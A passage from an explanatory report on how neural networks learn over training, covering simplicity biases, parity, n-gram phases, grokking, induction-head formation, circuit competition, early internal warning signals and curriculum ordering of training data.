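*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this explanation to nonlinear networks. It defines a simple solution as one that the architecture can express with few units. A unit may be a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied at every position in an image). Two neurons with identical weights receive identical changes at every step, so they remain identical and act as one. A large network can therefore behave for a long time like a much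 smaller one. Typically, it approaches the best solution that one unit can express and stays near that saddle point while another unit slowly starts to act separately. Its loss then drops as it moves to the best solution for two units. Networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones, learn functions with more and more kinks as training continues.

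Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why units take on their roles at different times. In linear networks, stronger patterns in the data grow faster, as in the formula above. In some other architectures, including a simplified form of attention, the cause is chance differences between the starting weights, so the random seed partly determines which attention head develops first. The simplest example is a weight v that grows at the rate v². If one weight starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller one has reached only 0.04.

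The team tested the different predictions of these two causes in simulations. With all the patterns equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the one at the start. The simplified attention model kept its plateaus, but they became shorter. Adding more units shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because the largest starting weights were then closer together, but made little difference in the linear network.

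The mathematics of these dynamics covers only two-layer networks, and parts of it are heuristic. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. They also describe where the account fails. Networks with the smooth tanh function probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general, because they don't stay equivalent to a smaller network when their neurons grow identically. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't either, because they start too far from any small-network solution.

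Smaller starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen a network's tendency to learn one component of a task at a time, according to research reviewed in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that no unified theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

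### Spectral bias and networks that barely change

Very wide networks can also train without encountering saddle points. If the starting weights or the output scale are large enough, each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data. The network then behaves like a linear regression on a fixed set of functions. Simon and colleagues call this the lazy regime, in contrast to the rich regime, in which the network's internal features change substantially.

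Lazy networks still learn some things before others. Theodosis, in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, sets out the equation for linear regression, in which each step of gradient descent shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor:

new error = (1 − learning rate × λ) × old error

Each independent direction in the input has its own λ, which is large if the data vary a lot in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with λ = 5 has 0.1% of its error left after ten steps, while one with λ = 0.5 still has 60%. These percentages don't depend on how strongly the direction correlates with the answer.

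In a lazy network, the directions are functions of the input, and for common architectures the smooth functions tend to have larger values of λ, which is one explanation of spectral bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) cites studies of spectral bias that include evidence that lower frequencies are learned first and evidence that the functions with the largest λ are. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small random batches.) A lazy network's error falls steadily from the first step, without the plateaus of the rich regime, so networks can show a similar learning order for different reasons.

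### Why parity is hard

The hard feature in the 32-bit example is a parity, meaning that the answer depends on whether a sum of bits is odd. The smallest case is XOR, the parity of two bits:

| First bit | Second bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1 half the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1. The same is true of the second bit, so neither bit alone correlates with the answer. In the formula for the linear network, s is therefore 0, and the network has nothing to learn. With four bits, even knowing three of them leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so no single bit, pair or triple carries any information about the answer.

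A nonlinear network can do better than a linear one because its neurons respond to products of inputs. If each of two bits is −1 or +1, the square of their sum is 4 when they match and 0 when they differ, so a single neuron that squares its input can compute XOR. But these signals are weak at the start of training. For four bits, the useful signal is in the product of all four, and its size depends on the product of four weights, which is 0.0001 if each weight is 0.1. The signal for the easy feature depends on only one such weight at the first layer.

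Parity also shows that the size of the smallest network is a poor guide to learning order. With S as the sum of W, X, Y and Z, four ReLU neurons are enough:

parity = ReLU(S) − 2·ReLU(S − 1) + 2·ReLU(S − 2) − 2·ReLU(S − 3)

Theodosis explains that the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to the number of bits. The bits that matter can be identified with ordinary algebra from about twice as many examples as there are bits. However, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of bits.

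The reason is that different parities are uncorrelated with one another. With d bits there are 2^d subsets whose parity could be the answer. At any setting of the network's weights, the slopes can carry information about only a few of these subsets, and for a typical subset the useful part of the slope is on the order of 1/2^(d/2). For 32 bits that is about 1/65,000, and it halves with every two bits added. The hard feature in the example is learnable because its subset is unusually small. Only 35,960 of the possible subsets contain exactly four bits, and networks with small weights are much more sensitive to products of four inputs than to products of sixteen.

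Theodosis gives another case in which the size of the smallest network that can represent a dataset is a misleading measure of how hard the dataset is to learn. Two datasets are equally easy to represent, but a straight line separates most of the points in only one of them. Gradient descent finds that line quickly, then has much more trouble learning the rest of the pattern than it does on the other dataset.

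### From means to higher-order statistics in images

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues found evidence that real networks first learn an essentially linear classifier, which becomes more complex as training continues. They left open why this happens and which measure of complexity is the right one.

Refinetti and colleagues proposed that the important quantity is the order of the statistics a network uses. They called the tendency to use low-order statistics first "distributional simplicity bias". To test it, they made imitations of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest imitation kept only the mean and covariance of the pixels in each class, and its images were coloured blurs. Two image generators produced more realistic imitations that also captured some of the higher-order statistics.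 The team then trained networks with the same architecture and starting weights on the real photographs and on each imitation, and tested them all on real photographs.

For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on blurs was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. So the network trained on real photographs could have learned whatever improved its accuracy in those steps from means and covariances alone. The networks trained on the more realistic imitations kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The same thing happened in a simple two-layer network, several deep convolutional networks and an image transformer.

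Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks use the same information, and Refinetti and colleagues acknowledge that finer measures are needed. Small random starting weights may contribute to the bias by making any network sensitive to low-order statistics at first, for the reasons given in the section on parity, but they can't be the only cause. In another experiment, they started from a network that had already been trained on a much larger image collection and had large, strongly correlated weights, and the learning order remained.

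Their simplest experiment separates two measures that usually go together, the complexity of the function a network computes and the complexity of the statistics it uses. They trained a single neuron to distinguish points drawn from two rectangles, with additional inputs that were irrelevant. A single neuron can only draw a straight boundary, so its function never became more complex, but the boundary turned during training. At first it depended only on the average position of each class, then also on how the points in each class spread out, and finally on fourth-order statistics, which brought it close to the ideal line.

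### From single words to longer phrases in language models

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) connected this research to text by proving that the statistics of n-grams (runs of n tokens) are equivalent to moments. Each token can be represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that token. Averaging these lists gives the frequency of every token, which is the unigram statistic. Multiplying the entries for neighbouring tokens and averaging the products gives the frequency of every pair, which is the bigram statistic.

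Belrose and colleagues also tested language models on artificial text that matches real text only in low-order statistics, such as the frequencies of adjacent word pairs. If a model learns low-order statistics first and higher-order ones later, its loss on this text should fall and then rise. Biderman and colleagues describe the resulting curves as U-shaped. With longer sequences, Belrose and colleagues found that the loss fell again later in training. They attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in its input. A capable model can detect that the text is random and adjust its predictions.

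Later research found the same sequence in more kinds of model. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov and colleagues report that three simple quantities account for much of a language model's behaviour throughout training: how frequent a word is, how likely it is after the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. As Biderman and colleagues summarise it, the model's predictions correlate with unigram probabilities very early in training, with bigram probabilities soon after, then with trigrams and so on. The pattern held in transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-word prediction task itself may determine these phases.

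The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with 130 to 169 million parameters, and were trained on about 2 billion tokens. The study considered only runs of at most five tokens, and its measures did not explain all of the variation in behaviour, even in the smallest models.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) adds that, as training continues, models' predictions move away from rules based on short contexts while still becoming more similar to rules based on longer ones. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) uses a different mathematical description of the model's predictions and likewise finds that models learn higher-order correlations progressively.

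A model's predictions could resemble bigram probabilities without any part of the model being responsible for bigrams. Chang and Bergen therefore looked for such a part in *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025). They used a method that learns which weights can be switched off while preserving a chosen behaviour, and found subnetworks that are both necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions. These subnetworks are also important to the full model's performance. Biderman and colleagues cite the work as evidence that the bigram subnetwork forms early in training. If it does, the model later stops predicting from bigrams alone but still relies on the weights that compute them.

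### Simple or merely frequent

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that simplicity is not the underlying cause. Networks may just learn the patterns that occur disproportionately often, while nature, or the way people collect data, makes low-order and low-frequency patterns the common ones. (The "frequency" of spectral bias concerns waves and has nothing to do with how often a pattern occurs.)

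The sequence from unigrams to trigrams can't be used to choose between these explanations, because lower-order patterns in text are more frequent almost by definition. A run of three words can never occur more often than the pair it contains. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 50,000 different contexts for a bigram rule but 2.5 billion for a trigram rule, so each trigram context has far fewer examples on average.

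Controlled experiments do better because they can hold one property fixed while changing another:

| Experiment | What stays the same | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron on two rectangles | form of the function | order of the statistics | lower orders first |
| Two features of a 32-bit string | how many examples each feature applies to | strength, order, Fourier frequency, network size | easy feature first |
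| 500 parity tasks, each with three bits | form of the task | how common the task is | common tasks first, roughly |

The 500 tasks in the study by Michaud and colleagues show that how often a pattern occurs affects learning order when complexity is constant. The 32-bit string is evidence that frequency isn't the only factor, because both of its features apply to every example and the network still learns the easy one first.

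A defender of the frequency explanation could reply that we should count each rule separately. The easy feature consists of two rules, one for A = 0 and one for A = 1, and each applies to half the examples. To get the parity of four bits from a table of cases, a network would need 16 rules, each applying to one example in 16, so by this count the easy feature is more frequent. But this reply depends on treating the parity as 16 patterns instead of one, and choosing what counts as one pattern already involves a judgement about what is simple. Unless we fix that choice before training, the explanation is circular again.

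A sharper test would make the complex pattern common and the simple one rare. By the formula for linear networks, a pattern that appears in half as many examples has half the strength, so frequency and correlation can make up for each other. But parity has a strength of zero however often it appears. In a nonlinear network, where parity produces a faint signal, enough repetition might make the network learn it earlier. Neither the 32-bit comparison in the table nor the 500 tasks includes this test.

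Spectral bias and the strength of linear correlation can also conflict. Suppose x is spread evenly between −π and π, and a network has to learn both cos(x) and sin(3x), using a separate output for each. The function cos(x) has zero correlation with x because it takes the same value at x and −x. The function sin(3x) oscillates three times as fast but has a correlation of about 0.26 with x. If the network learns low frequencies first, it should learn cos(x) before sin(3x), but if it learns strong linear correlations first, the order should be reversed. Biderman and colleagues note that spectral and distributional simplicity bias are not straightforward generalizations of each other, since spectral bias concerns the function a network learns and distributional simplicity bias concerns the data. They treat a unified account as an open question.

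Biderman and colleagues also describe a case from biology that nobody has clearly matched to any of these theories. OpenFold is a network that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Early in training, its predictions are nearly flat versions of its final ones, and it appears to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. The early predictions are close to the best lower-dimensional approximations that principal component analysis would calculate. That method ranks directions by how much of the variation they explain, much as a linear network learns its strongest patterns first. But OpenFold is far from linear, and Biderman and colleagues ask whether existing theory could have predicted the result.

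## How internal mechanisms form, change and disappear during training

So far, this report has mostly described the order in which networks learn behaviours. The mechanism behind a behaviour may form long before the behaviour appears, and it may keep changing while the behaviour stays the same. To track the mechanism, researchers have to measure the network's internals at many checkpoints. They have done this most completely for a very small network that learned to add.

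### Grokking: the mechanism forms before the behaviour

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They repeatedly trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

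The network soon got every training question right, while its accuracy on the test questions stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking" in 2022.

To find out what happened during the plateau, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It converts each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. For a whole number k, the angle for the number a is w × a, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two numbers with school trigonometry:

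cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by

score of c = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several values of k

When c is correct, every angle in the sum is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. The network in the main experiment used five values of k, which the paper calls key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

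Ablation supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse, and removing everything except the five improved it by 70%.

Once they understood the finished mechanism, the team could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of it was already there. A progress measure is a number calculated from a network's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms, so it can track the mechanism before the behaviour changes. They defined two:

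- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the general mechanism improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when the five key frequencies are missing and everything else remains. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so losing five hardly affects them. The general mechanism can't work without the five, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on it.

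Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

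The general mechanism was therefore in place before test accuracy jumped. During the plateau, the memorized solution still interfered with answers to new questions. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of the memorized solution to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the general mechanism solves the task with smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together.

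Both progress measures depend on hindsight, since the team took the five frequencies from the final network. They also tracked two quantities that require less of it. The Gini coefficient, which here measures how unevenly the weights are spread across frequencies, rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly throughout circuit formation, but a falling total doesn't show what a network is about to learn. Only the two measures built from the finished mechanism showed early on that this particular mechanism was growing. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

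It is also unclear how much of the findings from grokking experiments carries over to language models. Barez and colleagues point out that language models are trained with different dataset sizes, weight decay and numbers of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results transfer.

### How induction heads form

Induction heads are the best-studied case in language models. Suppose a model has read A B C A B and has to predict the next token. The usual mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token before it:

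| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record of the preceding token | none | A | B | C | A |

The model makes its prediction at position 5, where the current token is B. The induction head attends to position 3 because its record is also B, and copies the token there, C, into the prediction. The tokens can be anything, so the mechanism works even on sequences that never occurred in training.

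In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues tracked how induction heads form. As Barez and colleagues describe the results, early checkpoints used token frequencies to predict the next token, and the first A B did not improve their predictions. Induction heads then formed within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

Olsson and colleagues also measured how much the models benefited from earlier text:

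in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. If those losses are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means that the extra context helps more. The model's general competence affects both losses, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. The score improved sharply while the heads were forming, but the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

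Timing alone doesn't prove causation, and a lot else happens in this window. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads that follow grammatical relations can also form in it. At about the same time, the model's predictions become most useful for estimating how long people take to read each word. They later become less useful for this, even though the model keeps improving.

Olsson and colleagues intervened in how induction circuits form by changing the architecture so that the attention calculation at each position already included information about the preceding token. This "smeared key" supplies the information that a previous-token head otherwise would, so a complete induction circuit fits in a single layer. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition to in-context learning came earlier.

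Making the circuit easier to build changed when the ability appeared and whether it appeared at all, which is much better evidence than the timing alone. The intervention doesn't isolate the circuit completely, because access to the preceding token could also help a one-layer model in other ways.

### An abrupt change from gradual parts

Behaviour can change abruptly without any single head changing abruptly. In 2024 Singh and colleagues found that in controlled settings many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually. The heads' contributions largely add up, and the sharp transition comes from the total.

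An invented example shows one way this can happen. Ten heads each add the same amount to the score of the right token, and 999 wrong tokens each have a score of 0. The model turns scores into probabilities with softmax, so the right token has a probability of eˢ / (eˢ + 999), where s is its total score.

| Contribution of each head | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
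| Total score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of the right token | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

Each head's contribution grows at a constant rate, but most of the gain in probability comes as that contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.8. No single head "switches on" during that period. Removing any one head at the end of training would lower the probability only from 96% to 89%.

### Competition between mechanisms

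In the modular addition network, a memorized solution held back a general one. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derive a similar effect for induction heads. They study simplified transformers that contain only attention heads, and prove that if the weights start as combinations of certain interpretable directions, they stay that way during training. A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 such directions, and learning concentrates on four. Three of them make up the induction head: attending to the previous token, matching it with the current one and reading out the result. The fourth stores fixed associations, such as "Turing" after "Alan".

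The stored associations need only one direction and form first. Once they have formed, the examples they already answer correctly no longer push the model towards an induction head. The slope of the loss along the induction directions shrinks to approximately this fraction of its former size:

remaining fraction = r + (1 − r) × v

Here r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which have no stored association, and v is the share of the remaining questions in which the context contradicts the stored association. If both are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19, so the push towards an induction head is about a fifth as strong. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the push is about b times as strong. When induction heads appear therefore depends on the training text as well as on how complicated the heads are.

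Different induction circuits can compete. A model with three layers and one head per layer can build the circuit from any two of its layers. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models, varying the initial strength of only two of the matching directions, and found that these initial strengths determined which circuit won. They also plot the full course of training for 12 seeds, and the plots show which parts grow together, which identifies the winning circuit.

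The initial strength of a circuit's parts only partly predicted which circuit would win. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching direction started strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both its own matching direction and that of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to start strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3, which makes it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to win.

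These models have about 200,000 weights, and the team confined training to seven directions. But the result shows how two networks with the same architecture and data can learn the same behaviour while the mechanism forms in different places. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports the same outcome in a somewhat more realistic case. A 51-million-parameter language model trained from six different random seeds learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text every time, but used different attention heads in each run.

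### What happens after a mechanism has formed

Some induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, according to Yin and Steinhardt (2025), as summarized by Barez and colleagues. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. They eventually become more important than induction heads for learning from a few examples in the prompt. Because heads can change in this way, a label that is correct at an early checkpoint may be out of date by the end of training.

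An ability can disappear altogether. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that in-context learning emerged only if the same items recurred in bursts and many classes were rare. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in such settings, models can first use the context and later switch to associations stored in their weights, while the training loss is still falling. Regularization affected how long in-context learning lasted. Anyone who tested only the last checkpoint could conclude that the model had never learned from context.

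Musat and colleagues found the reverse order, with stored associations coming first. One plausible reason is that their models had less to memorize. Their experiments used only 16 common tokens, which a model can pair up quickly, whereas many rare classes take much longer to store.

A network's representation of a feature changes during training even when the feature persists. Researchers often find features with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activity, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Barez and colleagues explain that both work worse on checkpoints other than the one they were trained on. If the direction for a feature has turned by 60 degrees, a probe that reads the old direction picks up only half of the signal, although the feature may be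 as strong as before. To follow a feature through training, researchers first have to match its representations across checkpoints.

Studies that track features during training find that they form in an order similar to the one seen in behaviour. Inaba and colleagues (2025) and Ge and colleagues (2026) report that features for particular tokens and other surface properties form before abstract features and features shared between languages. Barez and colleagues add that individual features start out noisy and become coherent, and that their directions keep drifting after their meaning is established before settling.

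### The same function, different heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads through training in three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. The test sequences were random tokens in which one pair began to repeat, so a model could complete the pair only by copying from the context. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token to be copied was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions.

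Three such heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. They could have formed earlier, because the checkpoints are far apart. The previous Pythia checkpoint in the comparison is at about 1 billion tokens, so the heads could have formed in the window that Olsson and colleagues found. OLMoE has no published checkpoint before 20 billion tokens.

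The number of induction heads then changed little, but which heads they were changed more. Xu divided the number of heads present both at formation and at the end by the number present at one or both times, and got about 0.3 in all three models. In OLMo, the overlap is low only because the circuit began with one head and gained two. In the other two models, strong heads dropped out. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times and 1 times the baseline.

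Xu then ablated the heads that had dropped out, to see whether they still mattered. The answer depended on what they had become:

- In Pythia, three early induction heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text says. Removing them soon after formation cost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy on the test sequences. Removing them at the end of training cost nothing.
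- In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads came to attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Removing one of them at the end still cost 3.1 points, although it no longer passed the test for an induction head.

Xu argues that finding the previous occurrence is itself a step in the induction mechanism, so the OLMoE heads had changed roles within the circuit. Evidence for this comes from another OLMoE head, which always attended to previous occurrences and never passed Xu's test for induction heads. Removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. A test based on one attention pattern can therefore miss heads that the behaviour depends on.

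The evidence is limited because each model comes from a single training run and only OLMoE had heads of the second kind. By the end of training, the two models with dropouts completed only 4 to 5% of the random test sequences correctly, so a drop of a few percentage points would be most of their accuracy.

Attention sinks also show that attention heads don't all specialize at the same time. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, long after the induction heads had formed. In OLMoE, the share rose gradually on similar data. In all three models, heads that became sinks remained sinks.

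### When the training objective changes

Developers often train a finished model further for a different purpose, which can change its mechanisms again. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, that other teams had retrained this way. The original models generate text from left to right, while the retrained versions, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, fill in masked words using the text on both sides.

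For each task, Kong and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer and kept the top 1,000 connections in each model. They then compared the two sets and calculated the average layer of the important components, weighting each component by its contribution. The table shows approximate numbers of shared connections, converted from the published overlap scores.

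| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Average layer | Shared, LLaMA pair | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which person received something | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Name a year later than a given one | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

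Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserves the old pathways on the first two tasks, where the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and reorganizes them on the last two, where the answer depends on the whole sequence. On average, important computation moved to much earlier layers on the last two tasks, which supports this division. The shared connections support it less well, since the Qwen pair shares more of them on the missing-phrase task than the LLaMA pair does on any task.

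The comparison also covers only questions that both versions answered correctly, about 20% of the arithmetic problems. The retraining changed the data and the objective together, so the study can't show which of them moved the computation. It also can't show whether the change was gradual, because it compared only the original and retrained models.

### Early warning, in hindsight and in advance

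If a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, monitoring a network's internals might reveal a new ability before any behavioural test does. Grokking shows that a mechanism can form first. Barez and colleagues cite two examples from more language-like settings. Attention patterns that follow grammar appear before grammatical skill improves, and circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau, before the model learns the facts.

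Nearly all these demonstrations are retrospective, as Barez and colleagues stress. Researchers study the finished mechanism, build a measure from it and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints of a run whose outcome they already know. Likewise, changes in the local learning coefficient, a measure of how flat the loss is around the current weights, coincide with known stages of training, but nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

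Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* proposes a signal that needs less hindsight. It is the effective number of directions in which a head's output varies across inputs. If the output varies equally in ten directions, the number is 10. In Pythia's strongest induction head, it rose from about 3 at 0.13 billion tokens to about 27 at 0.54 billion. The head first passed the test for induction at the 6-billion-token checkpoint.

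That is weak evidence of a long lead. The number had fallen back to 13 by 1 billion tokens, and Xu chose this head because it turned out to be an induction head. The number also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so it can show that a head is specializing, but not what it is specializing in. In the 51-million-parameter model that Xu shows in detail, the relevant heads stood out at around step 800, about the same time as the ability itself appeared. Xu calls the method predictive because it can identify most of the heads in the final circuit at an early checkpoint, not because it predicts whether or when an ability will appear.

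A fair test would fix the measure and the alarm threshold before training, and would count false alarms as well as successes. A few studies come closer to this, though most of them forecast from something other than a developing mechanism. In 2023 Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between circuits in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. They used this explanation to predict two new effects, and then found that a network that has grokked can lose its general solution and that a network can generalize late but only partly. The predictions were about small networks on artificial tasks.

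Biderman and colleagues (2023) proposed forecasting which training passages a large language model will memorize, using smaller models or an early part of the same run. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task to predict whether the ability to do it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Both methods rely on behaviour and don't require knowing the mechanism.

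The closest tests of forecasting from internal signals involve fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Barez and colleagues report that directions in activation space associated with character traits can predict whether a fine-tuned model will misbehave broadly. In one method, researchers compare the training data with such a direction before fine-tuning and flag the examples likely to induce the trait. They have to name the trait first, so the method can't predict an ability that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues consider forecasting new capabilities in general still underdeveloped.

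## What changing the order of the training data changes

Checkpoints show when a network learned something, but not whether it would have learned the same thing from the same data in a different order. To find that out, researchers have to change the order and train again. If the final network turns out differently, training is path dependent, meaning that the result depends on the course training took as well as on the data and the objective.

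Researchers use the word "curriculum" for at least four interventions of this kind:

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering examples | when each example appears | the set of examples |
| Changing the mixture | the share of each kind of data at each stage | often the total amount of training |
| Training on tasks in sequence | the task the network is working on | the set of tasks |
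| Fixing one shuffle | whether every pass through the data repeats the same order | the examples in each pass |

Any of them might change what the network ends up learning, when it learns it, or only how stable training is.

### How order gets into the weights

The one-weight network used earlier to illustrate gradient descent, with an input of 2, a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, shows why order can matter. Example A has a target output of 6, as before, and example B has a target output of 2, so the right weight is 3 for A and 1 for B. One step on A moves the weight to 1.8, and one step on B then moves it back to 1.48. In the opposite order, B leaves the weight at 1, which is already right for it, and A then moves it to 1.8.

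The results differ because the step on A changes the slope that B produces:

slope for B after A = slope for B before A − learning rate × curvature for B × slope for A

The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight grows. Here it is 8, and the slope for A is −16, so the slope for B rises from 0 to 6.4. In a larger network, the curvature is a matrix and the formula is an approximation.

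With one weight, the difference may not last. If A and B keep alternating while the learning rate slowly shrinks to zero, the weight settles at 2 whichever came first. But if the network trains on A for a long time and then only on B, the weight ends at 1, and the network gets A wrong again. Training on tasks in sequence can therefore change what even a one-weight network has learned by the end. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) note in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* that how much a network forgets, and how much one task helps with another, depends on the order of the tasks and on whether the network replays old examples.

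Their survey also helps to locate long-lasting effects. Most training procedures keep running averages of past slopes, so the data affect later steps through these averages as well as through the weights. If an average keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step, the influence of a past slope halves after

log 0.5 / log β

steps. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, that is about 7 and 693 steps. The original Pythia runs took 143,000 steps, so if an early change in the data still matters at the end of such a run, the weights themselves must have preserved it.

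### Sorting a fixed set of text

Attempts to improve language models by sorting their training text have had mixed results. In *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, Campos (2021) tried several linguistic orderings and found no compelling evidence that they helped. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared several kinds of curriculum in models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with main runs of only 10 and 20 billion tokens.

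Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for much longer, up to 300 billion tokens. They divided the Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models, into samples of 2,048 tokens. They then trained Pythia models from scratch on the same samples in different orders, leaving all other settings alone. One order was random. The others sorted the samples from the lowest to the highest value of a score:

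- Age of acquisition is the average age at which people learn the words in the sample.
- Word frequency is the average, over the words in the sample, of the logarithm of how often each word occurs in American English.
- Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A sample with 100 verbs scores 3 if 30 of them are different and 6 if 60 are.

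Elgaar and Amiri trained models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on all four orders. They had the resources to train the 1-billion-parameter model on only the random order and the verb-variation order.

These orders don't run from easy to hard as a teacher would judge it. The frequency order begins with the rarest words, so its early samples include a lot of code, tables and specialized text. But code is fairly predictable, and trained models generally had a lower loss on samples with lower scores. The correlation between score and loss was 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.62 for age of acquisition. The highest-scoring samples include some strange text, such as a long run of the letter A and lists of Spanish verbs with translations.

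### The same phases at a different pace

Elgaar and Amiri used a hidden Markov model to find out whether a new order creates new stages of learning. This statistical model describes a process moving between a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state tends to produce its own range of measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

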